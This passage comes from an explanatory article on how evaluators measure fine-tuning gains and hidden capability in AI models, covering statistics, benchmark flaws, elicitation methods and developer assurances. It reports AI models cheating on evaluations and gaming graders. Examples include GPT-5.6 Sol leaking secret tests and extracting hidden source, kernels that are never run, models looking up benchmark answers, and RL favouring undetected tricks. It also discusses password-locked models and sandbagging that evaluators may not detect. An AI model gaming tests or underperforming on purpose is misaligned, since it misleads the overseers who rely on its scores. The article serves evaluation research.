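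$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{195}+\frac{0.38\times0.62}{195}}\approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, here about 9.4 points. Chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. METR's eight points fall short of this.

Even a true gain of 9.4 points would pass the test only about half the time, since the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true gain as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points. If METR's work added eight points, this experiment had only about a 39% chance of detecting the gain. The result therefore doesn't mean the improvements had no effect.

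The real error may be larger, because the 195 tasks come from only 12 families. An agent that can't use a browser, for example, may fail a whole family at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for such groups. On one reading test, the correction tripled the standard error.

### The same tasks, several times each

Some tasks are easy for both versions of a model and others are hard for both. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, so these differences in difficulty don't add to the error in the measured gain.

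Suppose a tuned model solves 16 more of the 195 tasks than the original. If it solves 25 that the original failed and fails 9 that the original solved, the standard error is 2.9 points and the gain is clearly significant. If those counts are 50 and 34, the net gain is the same, but the standard error is 4.7 points and the gain could be chance.

For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR ran the same models on the same tasks in two testing systems. The overall estimates for OpenAI's o3 had wide, overlapping margins of error, but the task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better in the older system.

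Repeated attempts reduce the error further. For $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each task by each version, Miller gives the smallest gain that a test will detect 80% of the time as

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much luck affects each version's result on a typical task, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. That example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates across tasks, but a tuned model is probably more closely correlated with its original. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest gain detectable with ten attempts would be about 4.5 points. More attempts don't reduce $\omega^2$,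 so beyond some point only more tasks will help.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by chance. They tested three models in two scaffolds, with two settings each, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, though nothing had changed between runs. In one case, two attempts at the same bug were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one attempt, the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

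The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes two runs of each version, a two-point gain takes nine, and a one-point gain takes 36. By the same calculation, confirming the 1.8 points that training added to Qwen3-Coder-30B in *SWE-MeM* would take 11 runs of each version. These numbers apply only to gains on the same 500 tasks. Whether a gain carries over to other bugs also depends on how well the 500 tasks represent them.

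Luck affects some tasks much more than others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs and failed one every time. Results on the other 16 varied between runs, so extra attempts are most useful on cases like these.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied about as much when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Setting it to zero also changed the apparent gain from training. DeepSWE-Preview is a version of Qwen3-32B that another group had fine-tuned for coding. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, it beat the original by 10.5 points when each model ran at its recommended temperature, but trailed it by 3.1 points when both ran at zero.

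Reporting the best of several results also inflates the measured gain. Suppose an evaluator saves ten checkpoints during training, tests each one once and reports the highest score. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the reported gain would average about 2.3 points even if no checkpoint was better than the original. Testing the chosen checkpoint again, preferably on new tasks, removes this bias. Training is also partly random, and only repeating it can show how much of a gain came from a lucky run.

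### Gains near the top of the scale

Five points can mean different things at different places on the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has got rid of a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has got rid of half. The share of failures removed expresses this:

$$\text{share of failures removed}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}.$$

The table applies it to METR's work on GPT-4, which changed the scaffold but did not train the acting model, and to further training by Cursor and Makora.

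| Comparison | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30 | 38 | 8 | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2, CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 | 40% |
| GPT-5, GPU kernels | 43.7 | 77.0 | 33.3 | 59% |

The first figure has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the true share could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 25%. Makora's gain on 264 problems is far too large to be chance. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor averaged several passes over its tasks. This reduces the effect of luck but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

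The share of failures removed counts every failure equally, although the remaining ones are usually harder to fix than those already fixed. It also magnifies noise when scores are near 100%. For a model that scores 95%, a lucky run that scores 1.5 points higher appears to remove 30% of the failures.

Some failures may also be unavoidable because the task is broken. If $C$ is the highest score a capable model could fairly reach, the denominator should be $C-\text{before}$. A rise from 70% to 80% removes a third of all failures, but if 15% of the tasks are broken, it removes two thirds of the avoidable ones.

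A test can also run out of hard tasks, so that even a large improvement barely changes the score. METR increased its number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set of 228 tasks as "nearly saturated". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) again described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

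### Broken and memorised tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Many of the gains from fine-tuning coding agents are measured on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024 but stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and models that had seen the answers as the reasons.

OpenAI checked 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. It found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails unless the model chooses that name. Other tests check for additional changes. One bug report describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other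 problems that the maintainers fixed at the same time.

These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the tasks that OpenAI did not check may include more faulty ones. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would therefore score about 84% at most. Some gains look larger against this ceiling. Du and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, which closed 18% of the gap to 100% but about a third of the gap to 84%.

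A model can score above the ceiling if it has seen the answers, because it can then pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of Django might have added this parameter, so the model had apparently learned about the change in training. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Claude Opus 5's published score of 96.0% is well above the 84% ceiling, so it probably passed some tasks through memorised answers or good guesses, unless OpenAI misjudged many of the tasks.

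Memorised answers can distort a residual gain in either direction. If the original model already knows many answers, its score is too high and there is less room to measure an improvement. If the outsider's training data include the same projects, or trajectories from a teacher that knows the fixes, the tuned model may learn answers the original did not know. OpenAI does not estimate how many of the 500 tasks models have memorised, so the size of this effect is unknown. Memorised fixes would have to be very common to explain most of the gain in the early fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved at least 250 more tasks than the original. But a few memorised fixes could easily produce a gain of two points, or ten tasks.

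OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as in the older benchmark, and others have tests that accept incomplete solutions. Lax tests are especially bad for measuring training gains, because a model can learn to skip work that the tests don't check.

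Correcting a test makes it more reliable, but scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and added 73 others. Its ability estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

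In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the rules of a task instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

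METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

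The same choice affects the measured gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks legitimately and cheats on 2 others. After training, it solves 52 legitimately and cheats on 10.

- If cheating counts as success, the gain is ten points.
- If it counts as failure, the gain is two points.
- If the evaluator leaves out those attempts, the gain is about seven points.

The seven-point figure is probably too high. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, so leaving out the attempts with cheating tends to remove hard tasks. The two-point figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Fixing the loophole and rerunning both versions is better. The prompts also need to stay the same, because METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model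 cheats.

Evaluators also have to stop models from looking up the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how Scale AI caught models finding benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. If an outsider's training teaches a model to search the web more often, the model could find more of these answers and score higher without getting better at solving problems.

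### Training on a flawed grader

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a reward more likely, including cheating that the grader does not detect. Suppose a model uses a trick that always passes in 2% of its attempts. In the other 98% it tries to solve the task properly and succeeds a fifth of the time, so its score is about 22%. The trick earns five times as much reward per attempt as honest work, so training favours it. If the trick spreads to half of all attempts, the score rises to 60%, while the share of attempts that really solve the task falls from about 20% to 10%. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes has the same weakness if the evaluator selects them with this grader.

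Models can use many such tricks when they write GPU kernels. Tehrani and colleagues found six, including kernels that the program never runs and kernels whose results it ignores. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a model wrote a kernel to satisfy an automatic check but never called it. The model's code also skipped the real computation under the default settings, which made the program look faster.

Makora's automatic check starts at the program's entry point and follows the names in the code to see whether they lead to a kernel. The check doesn't run the program, so it could accept a kernel behind a condition that is never met. The copy of GPT-5 that judges the kernels has to catch such cases. Makora also used a corrected version of KernelBench that leaves out problems a program could solve by doing nothing or by filling the output with a constant.

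Tests that are hidden from the model and kept out of training measure real improvement better. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents of very different ability got nearly perfect scores on the tests they could see. On hidden tests that combined several features of a program, the weaker models scored much lower, and even the strongest scored somewhat lower. A gain that appears only on the visible tests is probably not a gain in programming ability.

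Evaluators can also include tasks that have no honest solution. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. If a tuned model passes more of these tasks than the original, cheating probably accounts for part of its gain on ordinary tasks.

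## What a small gain shows about latent capability

A residual gain of two points shows that the model had at least about two points of headroom, give or take measurement error. It sets no upper limit, because an untried method might have added twenty. A small gain is evidence against large headroom only to the extent that the method would probably have produced a large gain if one had been available.

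### From a small gain to a probability

Bayes' rule can turn this into numbers, which are invented here. An evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has large headroom, meaning that some method within the budget would add at least ten points. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model and gains only two. If there is no large headroom, a result that small is 90% likely. If there is, the method still has a 40% chance of missing most of it and producing the same small gain. The probability of large headroom is now

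$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9}\approx 0.31.$$

The evaluator's belief in large headroom has fallen from 50% to 31%, which is far from ruling it out. With a better method that missed large headroom only 5% of the time, the same two-point gain would lower that belief to about 5%.

The starting belief also matters. With the weaker method, someone who began at 20% would end at 10% and someone who began at 80% would end at 64%, so they would still disagree about as much as before.

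Trying more methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three small gains from three unrelated methods, each with a 40% chance of missing large headroom, would lower the probability of large headroom from 50% to 8%. But outside teams often share training recipes, public task collections and teacher models. If all three methods would miss the same headroom for the same reason, the probability stays at 31%, where it was after the first small gain.

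The chance of missing a capability also depends on the elicitation method. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune a model on the particular dangerous task. Prompting is convenient because developers can reuse one helpful-only model for many tests, but a low score from prompting is weak evidence about what training on the task would achieve.

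### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody can measure how often a method fails to bring out an ordinary model's full ability, because nobody knows what that full ability is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore built models with hidden abilities of a known level. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Their programming model had 7 billion parameters and imitated one with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

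With good examples, most of the password-locked ability came back quickly. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject also restored ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

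Poor examples worked much less well. For example, some locked models were trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. They ended up better than Llama but often far below what they could do with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model to look for dangerous abilities.

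Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a way to check answers, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, because the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes good. It recovered less in mathematics, where those answers were rarely good, and a model locked to produce random text learned nothing.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *The Elicitation Game* and added models with a stronger lock, called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, combinations of methods still recovered the ability fairly well. On open-ended programming problems, only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked on these models.

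Fine-tuning on good examples seems closer to the method in the invented example that misses 5% of the time. Fine-tuning on poor examples, or reinforcement learning that rarely succeeds, seems closer to the one that misses 40%.

Both figures are probably too optimistic for real agents. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had trained most of their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a test with tiny models, abilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover as those hidden afterwards. The tasks were also single questions rather than sequences of dozens of actions. Fine-tuning could also fail to show what a model can do if the model deliberately underperformed during training.

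### Surfacing a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning on training examples can raise a model's score by drawing out a skill it already has or by teaching it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that translates French words. If the model translates well when the prompt asks it to act as a professional translator, it already had the skill, but if it needs a French–English dictionary in the prompt, the prompt supplied the skill.

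Greenblatt and colleagues count only skills that a reasonable prompt could elicit. Latent capability is a little broader because it also includes skills that modest training could elicit.

If a tiny change to a model produces a large gain, the training probably brought out a skill the model already had. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as a long text message. This is far too little to contain a skill like programming, so the change must have led the model to use an ability it already had. Closing the rest of the gap may have required teaching the model something new.

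Fast learning is another clue, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* turns it into a measurement. The model predicts each training answer $y_i$ before it trains on it, and the measure adds up how many bits of information the answers contain that the model did not predict. It then subtracts the same total for the finished model:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-\log_2 p_n(y_i)\big].$$

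Here $p_{i-1}(y_i)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $i$ just before training on it, and $p_n(y_i)$ is the probability the finished model gives to the same answer. The difference measures how much useful information the model absorbed.

Suppose a model guesses on ten yes-or-no questions and then gets nearly everything right. It has absorbed about 10 bits, which suggests that it only had to identify the task. A model that improves slowly over 1,000 questions, with a loss averaging 0.3 bits per question above that of its final version, has absorbed 300 bits. Accuracy might rise by the same amount in both cases. The paper warns that neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates surfacing an existing ability from teaching a new one, so a quick gain suggests surfacing but doesn't prove it.

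Transfer to other tasks can also help show whether training drew out an existing skill or taught a new one. In the password experiments, training on one subject improved performance on another. The examples could not have taught the second subject, so the model must already have had that skill. The C-to-Rust training improved translation but not general bug repair, which is consistent with teaching a narrow skill.

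### What repeated attempts can show

An evaluator can also look for a skill before training by giving the model many attempts at a task. If the model succeeds even once in 64 attempts, without guessing or cheating, it already has the skill, and training only has to make it reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes how Yue and colleagues used this check in 2025 on models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the untrained ones often caught up after enough attempts, which fits the view that such training mostly makes models more reliable.

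Agents may be able to learn more than this, because they can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on expert examples, using the same 200 practice problems for both. One test had 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found.

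| Model | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 77 |
| Trained on expert examples | 73 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 81 |

On a single attempt, the untrained model scored 36.3%, slightly ahead of the 33.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but it fell behind after about four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities.

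The evidence that training added new abilities is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model failed in all 64 attempts, while the untrained model solved one that the trained model never did. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail all 64 more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues found that training had mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, which looks more like bringing out existing abilities.

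The comparison between the two trained models is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained on examples did not, while the reverse was true of only one. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Training on examples also reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15. An evaluator who tried only that method might therefore have concluded that the model could not do any better.

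### Skills that a model has only in pieces

A model may be able to carry out every step of a task without ever completing the whole. A coding agent might find the faulty file, write the right change when shown the file, and run the tests when told to, but never do all three in one attempt. Qu calls such a model composition-limited and proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can do each step when someone supplies the rest.

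In Qu's experiments with small models on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning failed to improve some models that performed every step reliably, because they never reached a complete solution during practice. A modest amount of training on combining the steps let them succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models that had seen problems with two linked parts could learn to solve ones with three to five through reinforcement learning, while models that had practised only the separate skills did not improve. In contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that had learned the separate skills could combine them in new ways after reinforcement learning, and that it kept its lead over the untrained version even with 512 attempts. The results may differ because of how often the models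 happened to combine the skills before training.

A composition-limited model can do each step of a task but can't combine them. Reinforcement learning alone may produce almost no measured gain in such a model, even though a small set of examples followed by the same training would produce a large one. Repeated attempts at the whole task wouldn't reveal that the model can do the steps, because it fails every time, but testing the steps separately would.

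Large gains can be misleading too. The early coding models and Composer 2 relied on stronger teachers or a very large budget, so their gains don't show that the original models could nearly do the work already.

For an evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker, it may not matter whether fine-tuning brought out an existing skill or taught a new one, because a new skill is just as dangerous. The difference matters more for attackers with few resources, who may be able to bring out an existing skill with a few dozen examples but usually cannot teach a new one.

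### More from prompts and scaffolds

Scaffolding, like training, can get more out of a model. METR runs most of its tests in two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold then carries out the best one. Some readers doubted METR's results because developers put far more work into their own coding tools than METR puts into these scaffolds.

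In February 2026, METR used its time-horizon tests to compare its scaffolds with two of those tools. It resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial tools may do worse in tests because developers design them for people who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further changes, though no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan before noticing that its solution was poor, then submitted it anyway. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. METR's versions of both tools still had some flaws, and the model that OpenAI tuned for Codex might have done better there than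 GPT-5.

The comparison shows only that two popular tools have no clear advantage on METR's tasks. Other scaffolds can still help, as Gupta and colleagues' scaffold did on Deep-SWE.

Much larger gains appeared in a series of optimisation experiments in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out what kind of poems a hidden judge scored highly. It wrote instructions for a smaller model that produced the poems, used a limited budget to get the judge's scores, and revised the instructions. Two changes together roughly doubled its final score at every budget. First, the prompt told Opus that a nearly perfect result was possible and gave general advice on how to search for one. Second, whenever Opus tried to finish, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy, which received a summary and all the earlier results.

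Opus 4.6 had been stopping too early. When a different scaffold only told it to work harder, it reported in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its budget left on average. The sentence about a nearly perfect result also helped GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 0.133 to 0.412. Part of the gain came from information users don't normally have, since nobody knows in advance how good a result an open-ended problem allows. The experiments also cover only one kind of task. Still, they show that recent models can stop well short of what they could do, and that getting more out of them doesn't require training.

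### When the scaffold has already taken the gain

Improving a model's scaffold can leave less for training to improve, and the reverse. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured the effects of both on two small Qwen3.5 models that planned multi-day trips within strict limits. Kimi K3 repeatedly studied the results and rewrote the scaffold, adding new tools for the smaller model and a file of lessons for each. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on fewer than 100 of its own best trajectories from the improved scaffold. They tested every combination on 72 trips not used in either step.

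| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Training raised the 9B model's score by 0.131 in the original scaffold but by only 0.007 in the improved one, which is well within the noise. An evaluator who tested only the improved scaffold would have found no real gain, although the training clearly worked. The model had learned to do on its own what the improved scaffold already helped it do. For the 4B model, the gains from training and from the improved scaffold partly added up.

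The models were trained on so few of their own trajectories that they could hardly have learned much from them, which suggests that the training brought out abilities they already had. But Kimi K3, a far stronger model, had written the tools and lessons used to produce those trajectories, so some of its knowledge may have passed into the smaller models. Training on the same trajectories with the answers shuffled lowered the 9B model's score by 0.227, so the gain depended on what the examples contained.

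Tian and colleagues recommend choosing between improving the scaffold and training the model based on how the model fails. They would improve the scaffold if the model mostly repeats itself or runs out of steps, and train the model if it finishes but produces poor work. For the 9B model, training cut the share of attempts that ended in a poor plan from 28% to 5%, while the improved scaffold had hardly changed that share.

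Training cannot capture every gain from a scaffold, because a model cannot learn to use information that its scaffold doesn't provide. On a set of web tasks, an improved scaffold raised the 9B model's score from 0.256 to 0.344, apparently in large part because it kept the last two web pages in view instead of one. Training on the resulting trajectories added nothing measurable.

### The debate about a capability overhang

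Some AI safety researchers use "overhang" to mean abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. They disagree about how large this overhang is.

Sceptics argue that developers have already achieved most of the possible gain. Companies now use reinforcement learning at huge scale and have strong commercial reasons to get the most from their models, at least in areas like coding. METR's work on GPT-4 improved the model much less than OpenAI's own training did, and waiting six months for a better model would probably have helped more than METR's work. When current models fail at difficult debugging, the cause often looks like shallow reasoning, which no prompt will fix. Spending far more computing power on each task might let current models match those six to twelve months away, but few users would pay for it.

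The sceptics also propose a test: if the overhang is large, someone should be able to bring the best models from a year ago up to today's level. Cursor came fairly close to doing this with Composer 2.5, but it used a very large amount of further training, so the result is little evidence about what a small amount can achieve.

Researchers who believe in a large overhang reply that companies rush to build the next model before properly studying the last one. They don't think it matters that nobody can list the missing abilities today. Since GPT-3, users have learned a great deal about getting more out of models, through techniques that few people could have predicted. Reasoning models, for example, showed that better training after pretraining could still produce large gains.

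This argument is strongest for work that developers have trained on less, especially messy tasks without an automatic check. A Claude model that Anthropic let run a small shop made many mistakes that the company thought better tools and more careful prompts could fix. The gains from training gpt-oss-20b for search and GPT-5 for writing kernels also support this.

Evaluators can put a rough limit on this kind of overhang by assuming that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on tasks its developer trained it for. The limit is rough because nobody knows exactly how skill at bug repair compares with skill at running a business, and it fails if the model also has hidden ability on the trained tasks. Even so, it fits the evidence better than a single figure for all tasks, since evaluators can infer little about headroom in running a shop from a small gain in bug repair.

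### When the tests cannot decide

Current tests may also be too weak to support either side. In the invented example, a test with too few hard tasks might make a small gain 90% likely whether or not there is large headroom. The evaluator's belief would then stay at 50%.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Few tasks in Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were still difficult for the model, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. They may have judged the model they used accurately, but they could not report what further training would add.

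Public reports can also omit what readers need to judge a result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises Google DeepMind for concluding that its models lacked dangerous cybersecurity skills without stating what score would have changed that conclusion. For three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model. Without thresholds and exact scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a ten-point gain would matter. The post also argues that poor elicitation often makes such tests underestimate models.

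### Relying on the developer's word

METR has partly dealt with these gaps by asking developers what they know. For its GPT-5 evaluation, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to the *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

METR did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR lists OpenAI's main assurances, three of which bear directly on hidden ability:

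- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. In its own checks, Codex seemed to do much worse than METR's usual scaffold, with a time horizon of less than an hour compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes, though the two sets of tasks differed. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate for the usual scaffold to about three and a half hours. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the 81 transcripts it examined, but it had no good way to rule it out. METR did not fine-tune the model in any of these checks.

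The assurance about elicitation could be valuable, because OpenAI has tried far more methods on its own models than any outsider could. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator sees a small gain and puts the chance of large headroom at 31%. The developer would give this assurance 95% of the time if there is no large headroom, but might still give it 30% of the time if there is, because it has not found the right method. The assurance would then lower the evaluator's estimate to about 12%. If the developer were equally likely to give the assurance in either case, the estimate should not change.

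OpenAI's promise covered only techniques that it knew of and that drastically improved performance, so it might not cover one that added ten points. Its researchers might also overlook the same potential gains as METR if both rely on similar methods.

METR still depended on information from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Cheating had made METR's estimate of the model's time horizon unreliable, so METR (2026) relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had also updated its answers to some of METR's earlier questions.

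Those questions were part of a wider project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the final report, but it let them remove confidential details, and any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information. A company that had found an unexpectedly large gain from further training could therefore have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part.
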